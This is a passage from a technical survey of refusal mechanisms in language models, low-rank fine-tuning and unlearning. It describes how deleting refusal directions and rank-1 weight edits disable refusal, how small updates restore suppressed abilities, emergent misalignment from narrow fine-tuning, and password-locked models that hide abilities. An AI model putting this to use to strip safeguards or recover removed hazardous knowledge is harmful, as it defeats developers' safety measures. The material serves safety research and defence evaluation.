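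A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the next layer adds the first entry to the second, giving (3, 4). If we delete the first entry beforehand, the result is (0, 1), so the second entry is 1 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of effect in Gemma 2 2B. Deleting a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector reduced the activation's component along that vector in later layers, and vice versa.

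They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer examined. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.) They found several directions that were nearly independent, in this sense, of the difference-in-means vector and of each other. Each new direction affected refusal less than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B their effects accumulated, and deleting four or more together suppressed refusal more than deleting the difference-in-means vector did. Deleting several difference-in-means vectors from different layers gave no such gain.

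This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced by intervening on the difference-in-means vector, so the search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of answer. They partly acknowledge this weakness.

Different search methods also find different refusal directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies models that decline questions about events after their training data ends, compares six ways of finding a refusal direction. The resulting directions fell into two families, one derived from activations and the other from how activations affect the output. Cosine similarities were 0.33 to 0.64 within a family but only 0.09 to 0.27 between families, with about 0.02 expected by chance. A direction that detects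 refusal well may be poor for controlling it. One classifier separated refusals from other responses as well as any of the alternatives, but its direction had the least causal effect.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that follow the instruction. They examined the model's mistakes, such as harmful requests that it accepted. The model had represented these requests as harmful, since their activations at the end of the instruction clustered with those of other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they clustered with those of other accepted requests.

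To test whether the two signals have different effects, the researchers asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding a harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the instruction, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second result is harder to interpret than the first. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that "No" is a refusal-like word, and that a true refusal would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting such words. If so, the direction might have made the model say "No" regardless of its judgement of harm.

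Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, avoids this ambiguity by deleting the direction instead of adding it. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, deletion lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgement score (0.73 in one condition and 0.75 in the other).

Two other 2026 studies also separate the harmfulness and refusal signals. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the middle layers of a multilingual model carry a harm signal that is largely shared across languages. The change that accompanies refusal is almost perpendicular to that signal (cosine similarity at most 0.10) and grows much larger in later layers. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that couples the two directions. It reports that some jailbreak prompts suppress only the refusal signal, some suppress only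 the harmfulness signal, and some suppress both.

The harmfulness signal may be useful because it is separate from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the signal stayed largely unchanged when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They used it to build a detector, which caught 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion to get past Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%.

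### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means vector for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unqualified professional advice, ambiguous questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Some pairs were almost perpendicular, and the vectors for safety-related refusals tended to group together.

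The researchers then added each vector in turn while three models, with seven to nine billion weights, answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. As they increased the strength, the models refused more prompts of both kinds, and the trade-off was much the same for every vector. The wording of the refusals differed by vector. The vector from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it is not human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

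The main results somewhat overstate how similar the vectors' effects are. At the reported strengths, most vectors made the models refuse almost everything, so their effects were bound to look alike. At weaker strengths, which are more informative, the non-safety types took effect slightly more gradually but followed the same overall trade-off.

Deleting a vector revealed a larger difference. Projecting out the safety vector suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the incomplete, ambiguous, unsupported and humanising requests. One vector computed from a mixture of all 11 types was much more effective, eliminating 70% to 87% of refusals in a pooled test. A single direction can therefore account for most refusals, but the direction a researcher finds depends on which examples are averaged.

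Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the types of refusal have in common. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A small core of features was active across many types of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few, such as features tied to legal disclaimers. The 11 vectors appear to be different mixtures of these features, which would explain why they point in different directions but have similar effects.

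### How one direction can control a larger mechanism

Suppose three signals in a model's middle layers respond to general harm, weapons and illegality. A later layer adds them into one component, z, and the model refuses when z exceeds 2. For a request about building a bomb, the signals might be 2, 1.5 and 1, so z = 4.5. Deleting the general harm signal reduces z to 2.5, and the model still refuses. Deleting the weapons signal as well reduces z to 1, and the model complies. Deleting z itself stops every refusal, and adding 3 to z makes the model refuse a harmless request. The direction for z therefore passes both of the original tests, even though a separate signal in the middle layers recognises weapons.

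In this picture, increasing any of the three earlier signals raises z, so different directions can produce the same trade-off. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such convergence in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. They computed one vector for harm in general and one for each of 11 categories, then removed each category vector's component along the general one, leaving a remainder perpendicular to general harm at that layer. When they added these remainders to the activations for harmless prompts in three models, most strengthened the general harm signal in later layers more than random perpendicular directions did.

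However, not every harm signal leads to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless prompts that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them.

Reblitz-Richardson offers a reason why the decision whether to refuse might be compact. At the token just before the reply, activations had only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models studied, including the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. He also swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests to see which parts refusal depended on. Only one harm-related direction within the model's moral subspace had much influence, and about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside that subspace. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to use a broader range of moral content, so one model's refusal mechanism is not a reliable guide to another's.

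Convergence on a single late component does not explain all the evidence. If all the signals met in the difference-in-means direction, deleting any of them upstream would weaken that direction, but deleting Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions barely weakens it. Those directions must affect the decision to refuse either later, closer to the choice of the first word, or by a separate route.

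One such route in reasoning models is the text they write before answering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed its activations along the refusal direction towards compliance and varied what happened to the reasoning text.

| Push towards compliance | Reasoning text | Requests answered |
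|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during the push | 94% |
| No | Taken from the previous condition | 48% |

The original reasoning text restored much of the refusal that the push had suppressed, and text written under the push kept the model complying even after the push ended. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, not only on the activations that the researchers altered. Yet when the push also shaped the reasoning, pushing along one direction overturned 94% of refusals. The result comes from a single model, but it suggests that written reasoning protects refusal only if an attacker cannot influence it.

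### Training refusal to use more directions

If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated, developers might try to spread it out. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the concentration to the repetitive openings of the refusals that models learn from, such as "I'm sorry". During training, the loss on the first word r changes with the final activation at the rate

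g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector for r, and Wp is the average output vector weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves the activation against g, and therefore towards w_r. If every refusal begins with the same word, every example pushes in the same direction. Labunets shows that the stable rank of the table of target words is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. It is 1 if they all begin alike, and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings.

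To test this, Labunets trained copies of OLMo-2 1B to refuse chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals using between 1 and 16 different opening words, and compared the copies when each refused about 60% of the questions. When the openings were more varied, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank and deleting a single direction reduced refusal by less. Labunets tested only one small model and did not try deleting several directions, and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

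Abu Shairah and colleagues trained three models on replies that give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain the ethical reason. All three models then refused every harmful test question, and they still refused most of these questions after the researchers deleted the strongest refusal direction they could find.

| Model | Refusal after deletion, standard training | Refusal after deletion, extended refusals | MMLU with extended refusals, before → after deletion |
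|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. In two of the three models, deletion then did more damage than it does in ordinary models, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other functions. This damage would deter an attacker who wants a capable model. But the refusal scores came from a judge that labelled replies safe or unsafe, so an incoherent reply could count as a refusal. After deletion, 11% of the Llama model's replies were incoherent. The researchers also deleted only one direction at a time.

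*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) instead disguises the refusal signal. Its method, AMRA, edits the weights so that random substitutes replace the activations that cause refusal, then adjusts later matrices to compensate. After an attack, refusal scores were 2.16 points higher with AMRA on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher on Gemma-2-9B. AMRA harmed general performance more on Gemma than on Llama.

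Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran the broadest comparison so far, testing seven defences, not including extended refusals, against five attacks on eight models with up to 14 billion weights. A model scores well only if it resists attacks and still answers harmless questions coherently, directly and accurately. Undefended models averaged 0.47. Two of the defences, AMRA and ReFAT, averaged less, and each of the six existing defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. In some cases, a defence appeared to succeed only because it had broken the model. One defence almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts.

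The researchers' own method, INSEP, averaged 0.80, against 0.56 for the next best. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. Training reduces the squared gap between the two groups' average components along that direction, divided by the sum of their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the ratio is 16/2 = 8. If training brings the averages to 3.2 and 3, the ratio falls to 0.02, and an attacker who compares averages learns little. Other terms in the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its normal answers, so refusal has to rely on some other structure.

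INSEP's lead warrants some caution because its designers also designed the score, and INSEP was the only defence trained specifically against one of the five attacks. They did not test attackers who fine-tune the defended model or optimise a new direction on it, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method does.

### The gate and the knowledge behind it

Refusal controls whether a model discloses knowledge that it still has, as in the case of Grok 4.6. The number of directions that control refusal does not indicate how many directions store the knowledge. A model could store 1,000 hazardous facts along 1,000 independent directions and have one further direction that determines whether it will discuss them. Deleting that one direction would make every fact available, but removing the facts would require deleting the other 1,000. Real knowledge may be stored more compactly than this, but experiments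 on refusal cannot show that it is.

The two also seem to originate at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's moral subspace formed during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training rotated it by about 40 degrees without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine similarity to the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was only 0.155, and it lay among the 10% of dimensions with the least variance. Researchers disagree about how much of refusal is new. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues showing that pretrained models already refuse a substantial number of requests. Even so, a model can learn to refuse from a few thousand examples, while its knowledge of biology or computer security comes from far more text.

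An unlearning method that only suppresses answers adds another mechanism like refusal. Spreading that mechanism over more directions would make it harder to disable, but the knowledge would remain in the weights.

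## How small a weight update can change behaviour

Fine-tuning can greatly change a language model's behaviour while changing very little of the model. In one experiment, researchers made a model with seven billion weights better at maths problems by training just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. An update that small can't hold a method for solving the problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Larger low-rank updates can hold new knowledge. This difference matters for removing dangerous abilities, because if a tiny update can hide an ability, another may be able to restore it.

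### How LoRA works

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a low-rank addition to it, called an adapter:

W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r. The constant α scales the product added to W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the update.

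At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the adapter multiplies b by the dot product a·x and by α, then adds the result to the layer's output. A rank-16 adapter adds the results from 16 such pairs.

A rank-r adapter for a d_out-by-d_in matrix has r(d_in + d_out) trainable values. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 weights, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable values (0.05% as many) and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 (0.8%). Models contain hundreds of matrices, and researchers usually adapt most of them. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports about 2.5 million trainable values for a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B and 81 million at rank 32. In this literature, "rank one" therefore usually means one pair of vectors for each of many matrices, as it did for the edits that delete refusal.

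### Intrinsic dimension

The idea that training needs few degrees of freedom is older than LoRA. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) tested it by letting networks train only within a random slice of the space of possible weights. For a network with D weights, the method amounts to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z holds the d numbers that training can change. The experimenters increased d until training first found a solution, and called that value the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

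Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and solves its task whenever they add up to 10. The solutions form a 999-dimensional surface, and almost any straight line through the starting point crosses it. Training one number, the position along such a line, is therefore enough to solve the task, and the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 999 = 1. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) bases its definition on this subtraction. A low intrinsic dimension means the task places few conditions on the weights, though the network that meets them may still be very complicated.

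Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea of intrinsic dimension to pretrained language models. They trained only 200 numbers to bring RoBERTa, an early model, to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that larger models tend to have a lower one. This may be because a model that has learned more in pretraining has less left to learn.

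The number of trainable values limits how much information training can put into an update, while rank limits the directions in which the update can act. An update with few trainable values can still have high rank. A random direction in the space of all weights generally changes every matrix by a full-rank amount, so training a single value can produce a full-rank change. A low-rank update can also have many trainable values, as with the rank-1 adapter above, which has 8,192 for a single matrix.

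### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combined the two restrictions. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the largest singular components of W (the top two in the main experiments), so the update mostly reuses directions that are already prominent in the model. The small matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share.

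The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 maths word problems, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

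The 15-point gain on GSM8K may be inflated. In a second comparison, Morris and colleagues use another team's score of 88.2% for the untrained model, which would reduce the gain to less than four points. Harder problems give better evidence, so the table shows accuracy after training on a more difficult set. The first and last rows come from the other team.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
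|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The update's small size supports this explanation, since 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which is only enough for 26 characters of plain text.

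However, the result depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and they needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave more existing ability for a small update to bring out. TinyLoRA's tests also covered only mathematics. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* covers more tasks and model families and finds a similar pattern. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

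### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the advantage of reinforcement learning by comparing how much information each kind of training provides. In supervised training, every token of a worked solution provides information. In this kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt receives a single judgement, which provides about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million trainable values. In the company's experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on maths problems. The main tests used Llama because Qwen's pretraining on maths makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

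It is also hard to use reinforcement learning to teach a model something it would not already say. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted secrets among the training questions, such as a random two-digit code for an invented user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning with GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so rarely earned a reward. So when reinforcement learning improves a model with a tiny update, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability.

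Supervised training can work at rank 1 too. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1, with a rank-1 adapter on each of 448 matrices. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three tests. On AIME 2024, for example, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than the TinyLoRA result that the model already had the ability, because the adapters have millions of trainable values in total and could have stored a lot of information from the transcripts.

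Other researchers have trained all the weights by reinforcement learning and then looked for the important part of the change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the rank-1 part of the change recovers the fully trained model's reasoning preferences. It does so by altering a few critical tokens, which activates patterns of reasoning already present in the base model. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the other components help to maintain world knowledge, instruction-following and safety.

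### A rank-one adapter that makes a model misbehave

Small updates can also bring out unwanted behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an example that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. They called this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

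Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which re-tests the finding, gives the adapter's scaling factor as α = 256, eight times the value that Thinking Machines used. The change acts along one direction but is not necessarily small.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for a common cause. For several misaligned versions of the same model, they computed the difference between average activations in the misaligned version and in the original. Nadaf reports that the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, even though the models were trained on different datasets. Projecting one model's direction out of its activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Projecting the same direction out of two other models' activations removed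 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

The adapter's output was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04, so the adapter did not simply write that direction into the activations. Deleting the direction from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%, although Soligo and colleagues concluded that the adapter needed the direction in later layers to cause misalignment. The adapter seems to have worked as a trigger, with the model's existing layers turning its output into the broader change.

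Nadaf tested more directly whether the mechanism existed before fine-tuning. He had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. These differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. The subspaces had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

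Adding this structure to the activations of the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Projecting it out throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace had almost no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice the training was meant to teach. Nadaf did not test its general abilities, so the projection may have left it unable to play any bad character. Projecting the structure out only after fine-tuning removed just 36% of the misalignment.

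Researchers disagree about how general the shared direction is. Soligo's and Nadaf's results come from versions of a single model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an exception in OLMo-3.1-32B, where a version trained on bad medical advice became less misaligned when its own direction was deleted, but more misaligned when the deleted direction came from a version trained on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three versions of Qwen2.5-3B used attention heads in three of the same places, but swapping those heads' activations between versions worked only partially. Low-rank training may itself affect the result, since *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the breadth of the misalignment depends on whether the fine-tuning is low-rank or full.

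These experiments suggest that a model can already represent a reckless character and that a small change can make it adopt one. Like the experiments on refusal, they concern a tendency. They do not show how many directions hold the knowledge that the reckless and cautious characters share.

### When a low-rank update runs out of room

Teaching a model new material takes a higher-rank update. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept learning after that, but less from each further step of training.

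The company concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the data and covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones. An adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than one on the feed-forward layers alone, even with slightly more trainable values (250 million compared with 240 million). Limited capacity helps to explain why LoRA fell short in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 20 billion tokens of code. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that even when the two methods score equally well, they produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions have very different structures.

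Tan and colleagues measured capacity in bits by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, every sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model can predict it better than chance only by storing information about it. For example, if a trained model needs only 200 bits to encode a sequence, it has stored the other 504.

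On a model with 2.2 million weights, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.4 bits per trainable value, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4, and full fine-tuning stored just under 4. Total storage grew slightly faster than rank, from about 29,000 bits at rank 1 to 670,000 at rank 16. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored at least 2 bits per value and were still improving when training ended. At 2 bits per value, a rank-16 adapter for a seven-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

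Experiments with facts show the same kind of limit. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". Higher ranks stored more, and performance fell first at the lowest ranks as the number of facts grew. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Back, Lee and colleagues found that low ranks stored the most per trainable value. These tests used at most 20,000 tokens, which may have been too few to fill the larger adapters.

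Pretraining made little difference to how much an adapter could memorise. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a frozen network with random weights and let training adjust the overall scale of its output. Most of these adapters stored 2% to 7% more per trainable value than the same adapters on a pretrained network. An adapter can therefore store arbitrary data even in a network with random weights, but training 13 numbers can produce good mathematical reasoning only if the model has already learned most of what that reasoning requires.

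### Selecting an ability and storing one

A rank-1 update can switch on a behaviour that the model stores in many directions, because a small change can let a much larger signal through. Many neural networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose three such units would receive (1, 2, 3), but an earlier layer subtracts 10 from each number. The units then receive (−9, −8, −7) and pass on (0, 0, 0). An adapter that adds (10, 10, 10) restores the whole signal. With 1,000 units, the adapter would still need only rank 1, but the signal it restored could vary in 1,000 independent directions.

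Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to distinguish eliciting an ability, which means bringing out one that a model already has, from teaching a new one. They measure how much useful information the model absorbs in training:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs to encode the answer to example i just before training on it. L_test is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode an answer it has not trained on. Memorising random labels gives an expected EDL of zero, because it does not help with new examples.

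Suppose a model does no better than guessing on a test of 1,000 four-choice questions, so that encoding each correct answer takes 2 bits. If the model knows all the answers but has misunderstood the instructions, one example might correct the misunderstanding. The first answer would then take 2 bits and the later ones none, so the EDL would be 2 bits. If the model knows none of the answers and the facts are unrelated, every answer takes 2 bits, or 2,000 in total. The model would also need far more examples, because with questions drawn at random, it would take about 7,500 on average to see all 1,000 at least once.

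These two models both start with low scores, but the amount of training they need distinguishes them. *Bits That Count* measures EDL in real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Most real tasks probably involve both eliciting and teaching, since a model may know half the relevant facts and also need to learn the format of the answers.

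The size of an adapter also affects whether a high score after fine-tuning is evidence that the model already had the knowledge. At 2 bits per trainable value, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could hold about six million bits. The correct letters for all 3,668 questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, take up only 7,336 bits, so the adapter could hold the answer key about 800 times over. A high score after rank-1 fine-tuning could therefore come from knowledge the model already had or from knowledge the training added. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers contain 208 bits, less than 3% of the answer key, so a high score after an update that small would have to come mostly from knowledge the model already had.

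### If a small update can hide an ability, another may restore it

A change of the same rank and size can undo any low-rank edit, including the rank-one edits that delete a direction. An attacker does not need the exact reversal, because any change that makes the ability available again is enough. If the developer only blocked access to the ability, many different changes may restore that access, and the work on intrinsic dimension suggests that a search along a few random directions can find one.

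Researchers build models with hidden abilities to test how well those abilities can be recovered. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trains models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, such a model appears to lack these abilities, but adding a few characters to the prompt restores them without changing the weights. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) use such models in *The Elicitation Game* to compare ways of eliciting abilities.

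The symmetry does not guarantee that recovery is easy. In the example with three units, subtracting 10 leaves every unit so far below zero that a slight change to the weights has no effect on the output. Gradient descent relies on such effects, so it would get no signal there, even though a suitable rank-1 change exists. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem if the model never produces the hidden answer, as with the planted secrets. An attacker who has some correct answers can use supervised training instead.

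The symmetry also applies only to suppression. If unlearning has erased 1,000 unrelated facts, restoring them requires a source for the facts and an update large enough to hold them. The amount of information needed to restore an ability can therefore be used to test whether anything was removed. This test works only if the restoring update is too small to contain the answers or if, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the final questions cover facts that the fine-tuning data left out.

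## Methods that remove a capability with a low-rank edit

Researchers have stopped models from doing specific things by deleting one direction from their activations, adding a rank-2 adapter, switching off five attention heads or changing a single number. Many of these edits do little harm to the model's other abilities. But a model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested, and most of these experiments did not check whether further training would bring the behaviour back.

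### Unlearning without a limit on rank

Low-rank edits compete with unlearning methods that put no limit on the rank of the change. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. Training normally raises log π(y|x). Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

L_GA = mean of log π(y|x)

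This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the text, which can ruin its other capabilities. A common remedy, Gradient Difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, eases off as it succeeds. It minimises

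L_NPO = (2/β) · mean of log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant. Relative to gradient ascent, the push on each example has strength 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the ratio of the two probabilities raised to the power β. At the start ρ is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, NPO pushes only 2% as hard.

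Li and colleagues' RMU works on activations instead of output probabilities. At one chosen layer, it minimises

L_RMU = mean of ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · mean of ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model during training, h₀ is the activation in the original model, u is a random direction, and c sets how far the target lies along u. If training brought the first term to zero, later layers would receive the same vector for every hazardous question and would have nothing to base an answer on. But the loss does not depend on the weights of later layers, so training does not change them or anything they store.

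### Erasing a concept from activations

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) removes a labelled concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a model's activations. The method needs a set of labelled activations. It guarantees that no linear probe (a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries) can predict the label better than a constant guess. Among edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change.

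The guarantee holds because linear probes fail exactly when every group has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group is its score at the group's average activation. Probes usually minimize a convex loss, one that curves upwards, so a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If all groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and always guessing that score does at least as well as using the probe.

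For two groups, the edit has rank one. Let μ be the overall average, δ the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. When Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is the same as the projection that deletes refusal if μ is zero and the entries are uncorrelated with equal variance. When the entries are correlated, LEACE changes the vectors less than the projection does. For example, suppose μ = 0, the groups' averages differ only in the first entry, so that δ = (1, 0), and Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The projection turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE turns it into (1, 1), because it replaces the first entry with the best linear prediction from the second, which has the same average in both groups. The average squared change is 1 with LEACE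 and 2 with the projection.

When BERT, an early language model, processed short biographies, the edit reduced linear probes' accuracy at predicting gender to chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in the profession classifier's accuracy between women and men shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158.

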